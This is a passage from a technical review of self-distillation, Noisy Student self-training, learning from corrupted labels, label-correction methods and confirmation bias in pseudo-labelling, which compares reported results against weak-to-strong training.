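A less well-known table in the same study comes closer to the weak-to-strong experiment. Furlanello and colleagues used four Wide-ResNets, another family of image networks, to teach a DenseNet-90-60. All four teachers had a higher error than the 17.69 per cent that the DenseNet reached when trained on true labels. The PGR did not exist in 2018, but we can calculate it by treating 17.69 per cent as the strong ceiling. The smallest teacher had an error of 30.05 per cent and its student 24.93 per cent, so the PGR is (30.05 − 24.93)/(30.05 − 17.69), or 0.41.

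| Teacher | Teacher's parameters (millions) | Teacher's error (per cent) | Student's error (per cent) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-1 | 0.4 | 30.05 | 24.93 | 0.41 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 1.5 | 25.32 | 18.49 | 0.90 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 9.2 | 20.88 | 17.52 | 1.05 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 36 | 19.08 | 16.79 | 1.65 |

The DenseNet student has about 16 million parameters, roughly 40 times as many as the smallest teacher. The largest teacher is bigger than the student but less accurate. A PGR above 1 means that the student did better when trained on the weaker model's probabilities than on the true labels. With the two smallest teachers, the student did worse than with true labels but still easily beat the teachers.

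Comparing these figures with the mostly less impressive ones that Burns and colleagues reported for language models is misleading, because the Wide-ResNets labelled the same photographs they had trained on. Furlanello and colleagues note that CIFAR teachers generally reach 100 per cent accuracy on their training images. A teacher may therefore be wrong about 25 per cent of new photographs and still label almost every training photograph correctly. The student then learns from nearly clean labels, even if it never sees the original ones.

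The smallest teacher may not have fitted its training labels perfectly. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023), a similar network, ResNet-20, had a test error of 32.5 per cent on CIFAR-100 but classified 94.3 per cent of its training images correctly. If the smallest Wide-ResNet fitted its training labels similarly well, only about 6 per cent of the labels it passed on were wrong, not 30 per cent. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by having the weak supervisor label held-out examples.

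In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images in half, trained teachers on one half, and then trained students only on the teachers' probabilities for one half or the other. Students became more accurate when they learned from the images their teachers had trained on, although they matched their teachers less closely. The paper calls this puzzling and attributes it to the fact that none of the students matched their teachers closely. The teachers' memorisation of their training labels could also explain it, because they made far more mistakes on the half they had never seen.

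Furlanello and colleagues also tried the method on language models. It reduced test perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, from 80.0 to 77.0 for one model and from 71.9 to 68.6 for another. But it worked only when the student also learned from the true next words. They suggest the student needed these because the teachers, unlike the CIFAR ones, were far from fitting their training data.

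### Noisy Student

In the other study that Burns and colleagues single out, the student had new images as well as a teacher. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) started with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They used it to label 300 million more images from a Google collection, ignoring those images' existing labels.

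Many of those images belonged to none of the 1,000 classes. Xie and colleagues therefore ran a small network over them and discarded any image it classified with a confidence of 0.3 or lower. For each class, they kept the 130,000 images classified with the highest confidence, duplicating some if there were fewer than 130,000. This produced 130 million training images, of which 81 million were distinct.

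The student was at least as large as the teacher and learned from both the true ImageNet labels and the pseudo-labels. The teacher labelled clean images, but the student had to predict the same labels from altered versions, for example with a different brightness or position. Dropout and randomly skipped layers made the student's task harder still. After training, the student became the teacher and relabelled the images for a new student.

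The first teacher had 66 million parameters and classified 85.0 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. Three successive students with 480 million parameters reached 87.6, 88.1 and 88.4 per cent. The last student beat the previous record, set by a model trained on 3.5 billion tagged Instagram images, by two points. The larger network reached 85.5 per cent when trained only on true labels, so its size accounts for only half a point of the 3.4-point gain.

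The PGR of the first round would be 2.6/0.5, or 5.2. The student had the true labels as well as 81 million images that the network behind the "ceiling" never used, so 85.5 per cent was not a ceiling for it. The high PGR therefore isn't a sign of exceptionally good weak supervision.

The robustness gains were larger. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because image classifiers get them wrong, the same large network scored 49.6 per cent without Noisy Student and 83.7 per cent with it. On images with added blur, fog and similar damage, its error score fell from 42.5 to 28.3, on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100. Xie and colleagues point out that some of their training alterations resemble this damage, which may have helped. That is less of a concern for ImageNet-A because its photographs are natural. Noisy Student raised accuracy only from 1.1 to 4.4 per cent under a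 strong attack that adjusts pixels to cause mistakes.

To find out what the noise contributed, they removed it from the unlabelled images but kept it on the labelled ones. The teacher and student were the same size in this experiment.

| ImageNet accuracy (per cent) | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| Noisy Student | 83.9 | 85.1 |
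| No altered images | 83.6 | 84.6 |
| No noise of any kind | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Noise in the teacher as well | 83.7 | 84.4 |

Without noise, the student lost all of the gain with the smaller set of images and most of it with the larger one. The pseudo-labels were probabilities, which provided little training signal in gradual self-training. Noise adds to that signal because the student has to reproduce the teacher's answer under harder conditions. Noise also encourages the student to classify altered copies of an image the same way, as the consistency term does in Wei and colleagues' theorem.

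Xie and colleagues also report that, for a given teacher, a student one size larger than the teacher did better than a student of the teacher's size.

| Teacher's accuracy (per cent) | Student of the same size | Larger student | Larger network on true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.3 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| 80.0 | 80.7 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| 83.2 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 84.0 |

The larger students did better by 0.7 to 1.6 points. But the larger networks were also 0.8 to 1.9 points better when trained on true labels alone, so extra size seems to have helped no more here than in ordinary training. The larger students lost little accuracy by learning from a weaker teacher. In the middle row, the larger student reached 82.0 per cent, against 82.1 with a teacher of its own size. In the top row, the figures were 79.5 and 79.9.

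However, these students depended heavily on the true labels. When Xie and colleagues trained four smaller networks on pseudo-labels alone, they were 4 to 5 points less accurate than the same networks trained on true labels alone. This version of the experiment is the closest to weak-to-strong training. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to the unlabelled images, which differ a lot from those in ImageNet. Burns and colleagues did not face that problem, because their weak labels came from the same data sets as their tests.

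### Similar gains without a teacher

Several self-distillation studies had used rather poor teachers. Mobahi and colleagues' ResNet-50, for example, was 80.5 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, whereas Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, trained a smaller ResNet-18 to 95.6 per cent. The students in earlier work may therefore have outperformed their teachers only because the teachers were badly trained.

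Self-distillation still helped in these experiments, though often only slightly. The ResNet-18 student reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, and with more elaborate alterations of the training images, self-distillation raised accuracy from 97.15 to 97.40 per cent. The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, from 78.2 to 80.7 per cent. In second and third rounds, accuracy fluctuated but did not rise consistently.

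Pham and colleagues take this as evidence against Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation, under which each new student should add its own features to those it learned from its teacher. The objection is weaker if the data contain only a few useful features, because two networks might then find nearly all of them.

Pham and colleagues also trained the ResNet-18 without a teacher, using sharpness-aware minimization, a method that looks for weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. The network reached 96.25 per cent without the elaborate alterations, which beat the self-distilled student, and 97.42 per cent with them, which roughly equalled it.

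Pham and colleagues found a clearer weakness in born-again ensembles, which average the predictions of several generations. Furlanello and colleagues had used one to reduce the CIFAR-100 error to 14.9 per cent. But when Pham and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of networks trained independently on true labels did better than a born-again ensemble of the same size. Successive generations became more and more alike, so averaging removed fewer of their mistakes. The two kinds of ensemble take a similar amount of training, so there is little reason to prefer the born-again one. A single born-again student can still be useful, because it takes no more computation to run than its teacher.

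### Students that could copy their teachers but do not

A student with the same architecture as its teacher could copy it exactly, and Stanton and colleagues asked why training doesn't produce such a copy. They measured fidelity mainly as the share of test examples on which the two models predict the same class.

In an easy case, training did produce a copy of the teacher. Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on only 200 handwritten digits, to about 85 per cent accuracy. They then trained a student with the same architecture on the teacher's probabilities for the full MNIST training set and up to 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99 per cent of the test digits and was no more accurate than the teacher. Burns and colleagues expect a capable student with unlimited weak labels to copy its teacher in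 this way.

In Stanton and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 student was at first more accurate than its teacher. As they added artificial images for the teacher to label, the two networks agreed more often and the student's advantage shrank, though agreement stayed below 80 per cent. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and so much more accurate than the student, closer agreement came with higher student accuracy. Whether closer copying helps therefore depends on whether the teacher or the student would be more accurate without it.

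Stanton and colleagues conclude that low fidelity, meaning poor agreement between student and teacher, is mainly a failure of optimization. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on only 79 per cent of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 per cent after 5,000. They then started students part of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights. A student that started three-eighths of the way there reached almost perfect agreement, but one that started a quarter of the way there did not. The student network could therefore represent its teacher's answers, but gradient descent did not find the weights to do so when it started too far away.

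This gives a student some protection from its teacher's errors, but it isn't reliable enough for supervision. The effect weakened with more labels, and none of these experiments tested students that started from pretrained weights. Agreement between student and teacher is also hard to interpret. Stanton and colleagues found that students taught by a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Goel and colleagues' similarity measure tries to correct for this problem.

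The disagreements between students and teachers are systematic. Nagarajan and colleagues compared the confidence of teachers and students example by example in more than 25 settings. On images, students were usually even less confident than their teachers where the teachers had low confidence. On text, students were often even more confident where the teachers had high confidence. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute both patterns to the stronger regularization that self-distillation brings.

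They also found that this exaggeration does not always help. They trained two ResNet-56 teachers on CIFAR-100, one that fitted all its training labels and one that fitted only half. Learning from the first teacher improved the student, while learning from the second harmed it. Switching to the true labels partway through training harmed the first teacher's student and helped the second's. On ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 teacher fitted 78 per cent of its training labels, self-distillation left test accuracy unchanged at 69.35 per cent.

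Nagarajan and colleagues' results on text show a similar pattern. They finetuned versions of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify film reviews (IMDb) and news topics (AG News), to recognise duplicate questions (QQP), and to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Each student had the same architecture as its teacher.

| Task and model size | Teacher's accuracy on its training data (per cent) | Teacher's test accuracy | Student's test accuracy |
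|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, small | 100.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| AG News, small | 96.3 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| QQP, medium | 92.3 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| MNLI, medium | 88.2 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| QQP, small | 85.0 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| MNLI, small | 72.1 | 69.9 | 69.9 |

Only the student whose teacher had fitted every training label improved. Six comparisons with small differences are not conclusive, but they agree with the controlled experiment on CIFAR-100. If self-distillation usually requires a teacher that labels nearly all the student's training examples correctly to produce a gain, that gain is a poor basis for predicting the results of weak-to-strong training, where the supervisor's labels contain many mistakes.

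However, these pretrained students had no advantage over their teachers, and the image students that did have one started from random weights. Goel and colleagues (2025) and *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead pair pretrained students with smaller teachers. In on-policy distillation, the teacher also scores answers that the student has just written, so it cannot simply pass on labels it has memorised for a fixed set of examples, as the CIFAR teachers could.

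## Experiments with corrupted labels, and methods that correct them during training

Self-distillation seems to work best when the teacher labels nearly all the training examples correctly. To find out what networks learn when many labels are wrong, researchers take a data set with known labels and change some of them. They can then tell whether a network has learned the true labels or the false ones.

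### Learning the pattern before the errors

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and left the training settings unchanged. A small version of Inception, an image network, fitted all 50,000 random labels. It classified 9.8 per cent of new photographs correctly, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The same network scored 85.8 per cent when trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network memorised 95 per cent of about a million random labels, and about 90 per cent even with regularization.

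Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. The CIFAR-10 training images have 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 parameters would be enough, and the small Inception has 1.6 million. The student in the "tedious" example outperformed its annotator because it was too simple to memorise 200 wrong labels, but a modern network has no such limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from these experiments that a network's architecture alone can't explain why it generalizes, and that an explanation must also consider factors such as the data and the training algorithm.

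The order in which a network learns is part of that explanation. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave 20 to 80 per cent of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images random labels and tested the network throughout training. Its accuracy on held-out images peaked before it had fitted most of its training labels, and fell as it fitted the rest. Over the same period, an imperceptible change to the pixels could change the predicted class of more and more images. The phase before the peak is now called early learning.

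According to *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), correct labels dominate this phase because they all push the network in the same direction, while the effects of wrong labels largely cancel. For example, of the thousand reviews containing "tedious", 800 have the correct negative label. With cross-entropy, each label pushes the network's score by the difference between the label and the predicted probability. If the network initially gives every review a 0.5 probability of being negative, the correct labels push towards negative with a total strength of 400, and the wrong ones push towards positive with a strength of 100. The two balance at 160 each once the probability reaches 0.8.

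By then, however, each wrong label produces a gradient four times as large as each correct one (0.8 against 0.2). The word "tedious" can't reduce the loss any further, so the network starts using details peculiar to single reviews, and fitting the mislabelled ones reduces the loss most.

Memorisation can cancel out everything the student gained over its labels. In *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026) trained an ordinary ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a nominal 60 per cent of the labels corrupted. With random errors, its test accuracy peaked at 82.5 per cent and ended at 59.9, still well above the accuracy of the labels. With artificial errors that depended on the image, its accuracy peaked at 68.5 per cent and ended at 39.7, no better than that of the labels.

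### Heavy noise and plentiful data

Zhang and colleagues found that test error rose steadily as they corrupted more labels. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reported much more encouraging results from keeping all the correct labels and adding random ones. A convolutional network trained on MNIST with 100 random labels for every correct one still classified 91 per cent of test digits correctly. Only about 11 in every 101 of its training labels were right, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85 per cent accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

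These results depend on having enough data. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. Including the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 examples to 510,000, a factor of 23. The share of labels guaranteed to be correct fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51, a factor of 4.64, and the square of that is 21.5. The growth in data therefore roughly matches the inverse-square relationship in Angluin and Laird's theorem, although the theorem is about picking the best-fitting rule, not training a network.

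Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. The network still performed well as long as the correct label was the most common for its class, even by a small margin. But they chose the learning rate that performed best at each noise level, and someone with only noisy labels might choose a worse one.

In these experiments larger networks were more robust to wrong labels, even though they can memorise more of them. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a single-layer network scored only 40 per cent on MNIST. Arpit and colleagues likewise found that noisy versions of MNIST needed a larger network than the clean version did, though they saw no relationship with size on CIFAR-10 with random labels. They suggest that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real data. They also found that dropout slowed the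 memorisation of random labels without lowering accuracy on clean data.

### Mixing the label with the model's own prediction

If a network learns the general pattern first, its own predictions may soon be more reliable than some of its labels. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, use those predictions to alter the labels during training:

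target = β × given label + (1 − β) × model's own prediction

The prediction in this mixture comes from the student itself and changes at every step. The soft version uses the student's probabilities, and the hard version uses its top class, treated as certain. Das and Sanghavi later analysed a similar mixture in which the predictions came from a teacher that had finished training.

Suppose an annotator marks a positive review as negative, the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive, and β is 0.8. The ordinary target for "positive" is 0. The soft target is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the hard target is 0.2. The loss on this review is 2.30 with the ordinary target, 1.91 with the soft target and 1.86 with the hard one.

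The two targets look almost the same but do different things. If t is the given label and q the model's prediction, the soft loss splits into two parts:

−Σ [βt + (1 − β)q] log q = β × (−Σ t log q) + (1 − β) × (−Σ q log q)

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the entropy of the prediction, which measures how uncertain it is. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99, so penalizing it rewards confident predictions whatever the label. Grandvalet and Bengio had proposed the same penalty in the mid-2000s for unlabelled examples, where confidence is all that training can reward.

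The equivalence holds only if training accounts for the target changing with the prediction. If the program treats the target as a fixed number, the gradient with respect to the model's score is q − [βt + (1 − β)q], which simplifies to β(q − t). This is the ordinary gradient made slightly smaller, so the soft version would only slow training down. The hard version doesn't have this problem. Kumar and colleagues found a similar difference between probabilities and hard labels in gradual self-training.

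In the example, the wrong label pulls on the model with a strength of 0.9 in ordinary training, 0.70 with the hard target and 0.68 with the soft one (counting the entropy). The weaker pull is still in the wrong direction, because a β of 0.8 puts most of the weight on the given label. Reed and colleagues settled on a β of 0.8 for the hard version and 0.95 for the soft one. At 0.95, the soft version reduces the pull only to 0.85, which may be why it usually helped less.

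On a set of faces labelled by emotion, ordinary training gave 85.3 per cent accuracy, the soft version 85.6 and the hard version 86.8. The gain was much larger when the network had to find people in photographs. Annotators had left many people unmarked, so ordinary training penalized the network for finding them. Average precision, a score that accounts for both missed people and false alarms, rose from 30.9 per cent to 43.6 with the soft version and 44.6 with the hard version.

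Reed and colleagues warn that too much scepticism about the labels may produce "a delusional agent". They started from a network already trained in the ordinary way, so that its first predictions were reasonable. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues tried in 2023 is a later method of the same kind.

### Deciding which labels to trust

Another approach is to try to identify the wrong labels. After early learning, wrong labels tend to have a much higher loss than correct ones, so a program can train only on the examples with the smallest losses. But if the network has made a mistake, it will keep selecting the labels that agree with that mistake.

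*Co-teaching* (2018) tries to prevent this by training two networks at once. In each small batch of examples, each network picks those with the lowest loss, and the other network trains on them. Because the networks have different weights, they may not make all the same mistakes. The method resembles co-training, but both networks use the same features, so the proofs about independent views don't carry over. *Co-teaching* acknowledges this and offers no guarantee of its own. The method also needs a rough estimate of the share of wrong labels, which determines how many examples it drops.

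Dropping examples wastes the images along with the bad labels, so *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) keeps the images. It fits a mixture of two distributions to the losses of all the training examples, one for low losses and one for high. It keeps the labels of examples that probably belong to the low-loss group and treats the rest as unlabelled. Again there are two networks, and each trains on the other's division of the data to avoid confirmation bias, in which a model grows more confident of its own mistakes. The networks also supply new labels for the unlabelled images and adjust the labels that were kept.

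*Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) describes early-learning regularization as adding a term to the loss that penalizes predictions for moving away from the average of the network's earlier ones, without sorting the examples. The method measures closeness by multiplying the two sets of probabilities class by class and adding up the results. If the average gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive, a new prediction of 0.9 scores 0.82, while a prediction of 0.1, from a network that has memorized the wrong label, scores only 0.18. The penalty is essential, since *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) reports that if the network simply trains on the averaged predictions, these also end up fitting the wrong labels.

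Generalized cross-entropy, the compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error, reduces the influence of labels to which the network gives a low probability. If the network gives the labelled class a probability of u, the loss is (1 − u^r)/r, where r is between 0 and 1. The gradient from each label is u^r times what it would be under cross-entropy. With r at 0.7, a label given a probability of 0.9 keeps 93 per cent of its cross-entropy gradient, and one given 0.1 keeps 20 per cent.

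Methods that correct the loss with a known table of error rates, such as Patrini and colleagues' forward correction, don't provide this protection. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) points out that a network able to memorise its training set may gain nothing from such a correction. The loss on a single positive label is lowest when the network predicts that the review is certainly positive, with or without the correction. The correction works when the network fits groups of similar reviews together, but a network that memorises fits each review separately.

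*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collects results for these methods on photographs from the web. On mini-WebVision, which has about 66,000 images in 50 classes, co-teaching reached 63.6 per cent accuracy, early-learning regularization 76.3 and DivideMix 77.3. On a set of bird photographs, co-teaching scored higher than DivideMix, with 76.7 per cent against 74.4. A later variant of generalized cross-entropy scored 75.6 per cent there, and ordinary training 64.4.

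### Mistakes by search engines and people

Researchers first tested most of these methods on randomly flipped labels, which are easy to produce in any quantity. With real errors, they usually don't know which labels are wrong or how many. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, built a data set to get around this. They searched Google for images of each class in two existing collections and paid annotators to judge whether each result belonged to that class, collecting about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images. They then replaced a chosen share of the original training images, from 5 to 80 per cent, with web images that the search had returned for the same class but annotators had judged not to belong to it.

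A wrong search result usually looks something like the right one, whereas a random flip can label a truck as a frog. Web errors are also more likely for some images than for others, and many of the images belong to none of the classes. This last difference may make web errors less harmful. When Rolnick and colleagues took their mislabelled images from a different data set, accuracy fell only about half as much as when the images came from the original one.

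Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, studied human mistakes by paying workers to relabel the CIFAR training images. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. A single worker was wrong about 18 per cent of the time, and a majority vote was wrong 9 per cent of the time. In the noisiest version, which Zhu and colleagues later used, an image gets a wrong label if any of its three workers gave one. That makes 40 per cent of the labels wrong, but real annotators would not produce such a set, because selecting the wrong answers requires knowing the right ones.

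All three workers were right on about 60 per cent of the images. If they had made mistakes independently, they would all have been right on about 56 per cent, so the mistakes were somewhat concentrated on certain images or classes. On CIFAR-100, where one worker labelled each image, the most common label was wrong for pine trees, shrews and streetcars. A student trained on these labels would tend to misclassify all three.

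Wei, Zhu and colleagues report that existing methods consistently performed differently on human label errors than on artificial ones, and they consider the human errors harder. The difficulty also depends on the student's starting features, since Zhu and colleagues' classifier did well on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels without any correction once it had pretrained features.

Sun and colleagues' results show how much a method's advantage can depend on the label errors. Their own method, Jo-SNC, compares each image's label with the network's predictions for that image and for similar ones, and replaces labels that seem wrong. If the network gives very different predictions for two altered copies of an image, Jo-SNC treats the image as belonging to none of the classes and uses it only to teach the network what the image is not.

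| Test accuracy (per cent) | No correction | Co-teaching (2018) | Jo-SNC (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 50 per cent random errors | 17.0 | 35.0 | 59.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 40 per cent changed to similar classes | 27.3 | 28.4 | 61.6 |
| Animals from the web, about 8 per cent wrong | 79.4 | 80.2 | 86.2 |
| Birds from the web | 64.4 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| Aircraft from the web | 60.8 | 79.5 | 88.0 |

Co-teaching gained 18 points with random errors but only one when labels were changed to similar classes. This is probably because the network learns frequent confusions early, as it does other patterns, so the wrong labels no longer have a high loss. Co-teaching still gained 12 points on the birds and almost 19 on the aircraft, so real errors do not always remove its advantage. Jo-SNC did well in every row, although CA2C, a method from 2025, came within half a point of it on CIFAR-100 with similar-class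 errors and on the aircraft.

These comparisons are rough because Sun and colleagues took most of the figures for older methods from earlier papers, and the network can affect accuracy more than the method does. Their seven-layer network reached 43.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with co-teaching and 20 per cent random label errors, while Lin and colleagues' ResNet-34 reached 62.9 per cent at the same nominal error rate with no correction.

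None of these data sets has labels that another model produced, but *ReLaB* (Albert, Ortego and colleagues, 2020) comes closer. It started with a few true labels per class and spread them automatically to images with similar features. With four true labels per class, typically about a quarter of the resulting CIFAR-10 labels in a class were wrong, and half of the CIFAR-100 labels. The mislabelled images tended to look like the correctly labelled images their labels came from. As a result, the losses in any single pass through the data were an unstable guide to which labels were wrong, and some classes had many more errors than others.

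Albert and colleagues therefore averaged the losses over 30 passes and selected the same number of images from each class. On CIFAR-10, with one randomly chosen image per class correctly labelled, these changes reduced the error of an existing semi-supervised method by more than 36 percentage points, to 22.3 per cent. Selection by small loss can still work on errors of this kind, but it needed changes that experiments with randomly flipped labels had not shown to be necessary.

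Even these changes would not catch every systematic error. Suppose a keyword rule labels sarcastic reviews as positive because they contain words of praise. A student that learns early to associate praise with positive labels will have a low loss on those reviews, so selecting low-loss examples will keep the wrong labels.

### The role of clean labels

Most of these methods have settings whose choice often depends on having correct labels or knowing what kind of errors the data contains. Reed and colleagues report the values of β that worked best, but not which data they used to compare them. Sun and colleagues chose their settings "empirically". On CIFAR-100, they used the share of random errors to adjust a setting that controls which labels the method relies on, but a user with real data would not know that share.

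Held-out noisy labels are adequate for choosing settings if the errors are random. But if the errors follow a pattern, this test can favour a model that reproduces them, as Wu and colleagues' stopping rule can.

Lin and colleagues instead assume that 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR images have clean labels. They use these images to train a small correction network that predicts an image's true label from its noisy label and the main network's features. The clean images have no noisy labels, so Lin and colleagues train a second output of the main network to imitate the labeling errors and generate noisy labels for them. The target for each noisy image is a weighted average of its original label and all the corrections so far. This extends Reed and colleagues' formula, but the clean images determine the weights. L2B, one of the methods they compare theirs with, also mixes labels with predictions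 and uses clean data to set the weights.

| CIFAR-10 test accuracy (per cent) | No correction, best point | No correction, end of training | L2B, end | Lin and colleagues, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent random | 87.9 | 71.3 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| 40 per cent to a similar class | 90.0 | 79.9 | 90.5 | 92.6 |
| 60 per cent to a similar class | 72.0 | 70.2 | 89.2 | 93.0 |
| 40 per cent dependent on the image | 82.7 | 54.5 | 85.8 | 91.1 |

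With random errors, stopping ordinary training at the right moment would have been almost as good as the 2026 method, so correction helps there mainly by protecting against later memorisation. With image-dependent errors, stopping at the best moment is still more than eight points worse than the method. When 60 per cent of the labels in a class change to one similar class, the wrong label is more common than the right one, and early learning provides no way to distinguish them. The methods that reach 89 and 93 per cent can use the clean images to identify the right label.

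The comparison with uncorrected training therefore partly measures the benefit of having 5,000 clean labels. But the clean set can be fairly small. Clothing1M contains a million shop photographs, an estimated 38 per cent of them wrongly labelled. Ordinary training on it reached 69.2 per cent accuracy, while Lin and colleagues' method reached 80.2 per cent with all the available clean labels and 78.2 per cent with a tenth of them.

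With few clean labels, the correction network makes more mistakes, and the main network then trains on them. The weighted average reduces their effect because it can give more weight to earlier corrections or to the original label. With 1,000 clean images and 60 per cent random label errors on CIFAR-100, the method reached 43.5 per cent accuracy. When Lin and colleagues used only the latest correction as the target, accuracy fell to 21.5 per cent, below the 26.8 per cent that ordinary training reached without correction.

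## Experiments in which self-training reinforces its own errors

Lin and colleagues' corrections depended partly on what the main network had already learned, so the network was trained on some of its own mistakes. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as a network's overfitting to its own wrong pseudo-labels.

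Suppose a model gives a sarcastic, negative film review a 0.6 probability of being positive. Self-training turns this slight error into the label "positive", and training on that label pushes the probability towards 1. It also changes the model's predictions for reviews with similar phrasing. If one round of training raises the log-odds of "positive" by 0.5 for all these reviews, the first goes from 0.60 to 0.71. A similar review that the model had correctly labelled negative goes from 0.45 to 0.57, so both reviews have the wrong label in the next round. The cues that became entrenched in Yarowsky's classifier were an early example.

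A common precaution is to train only on pseudo-labels that the model is confident about, but this raises the share of wrong labels if the model is confident more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose it mislabels 100 sarcastic reviews with a confidence of 0.95 and labels 900 other reviews correctly, but only 400 of those with a confidence of at least 0.9. Keeping only the labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 doubles the share of wrong labels, from 10 to 20 per cent.

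A confidence threshold can also make a rare class rarer. If 10 per cent of reviews are negative, and the threshold keeps 60 per cent of positive reviews but only 20 per cent of negative ones, then fewer than 4 per cent of the reviews it keeps are negative. A model trained on those reviews will probably become even less confident about negative ones, so fewer will pass next time. This can happen even if every label that passes is correct.

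### Measuring and reducing the bias

Arazo and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels for only 500 or 4,000 images. After ten passes through the labelled images, each network predicted class probabilities for the rest, and these became its training targets. New predictions then replaced them at the end of each pass. The researchers also penalized uncertainty, which pushed each prediction towards a single class.

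To measure confirmation bias, they took the images that the network got wrong and calculated how far its probabilities were from uniform:

certainty of errors = −average of log(probability), over all wrong predictions and all classes

A network's certainty can be measured by the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's output. With ten classes, this is 2.30 if the network gives every class the same probability, and 4.15 if it gives one class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. With plain pseudo-labelling, the network became much more certain of its mistakes during training.

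They tried two remedies. The first, mixup, discourages overconfident predictions by training the network on blends of two images, so a blend that is 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The second puts at least 16 images with true labels in every batch of 100. With 500 labelled images out of 50,000, an ordinary batch contains about one labelled image, so the pseudo-labels have about 99 times the weight of the true labels. With 16 per batch, they have about five times the weight.

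| Validation error (per cent) | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4 | 11.4 | 48.5 |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 | 46.6 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 | 41.8 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 | 38.8 |

For comparison, networks trained only on the labelled CIFAR-10 images had test errors of 43.6 per cent with 500 labels and 19.3 per cent with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling therefore seems to have helped with 4,000 labels and hurt with 500. The comparison is rough because the networks without pseudo-labels had the advantage of dropout and more varied image augmentation.

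With 500 labels, each remedy alone reduced the error by a similar amount, and the two together reduced it by nearly 39 points. Raising the minimum number of true labels per batch to 64 increased the error to 19.4 per cent, perhaps because the network then saw the same 500 images too often. Adding true labels to mixup more than halved the error but only slightly reduced the network's certainty about its remaining mistakes, so the certainty measure reflects only part of the improvement.

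Arazo and colleagues also penalized the network for predicting some classes more often than others, because early in training it tends to put everything in one class. With 500 labels and the strongest penalty on uncertainty that they tried, weakening this second penalty from 2 to 0.1 raised the error from 23 to 84 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that guessing would give. The class-balance penalty assumes that all classes are equally common. This is true of CIFAR-10, but Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) point out in *Training from a Better Start Point* that it is often false in practice.

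Wen and colleagues studied how many true labels self-training needs to get started. They used FlexMatch, a method that trains on confident pseudo-labels, to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The final pseudo-labels were almost equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. After 25 of the 200 training iterations, the model corrected few of its remaining mistakes.

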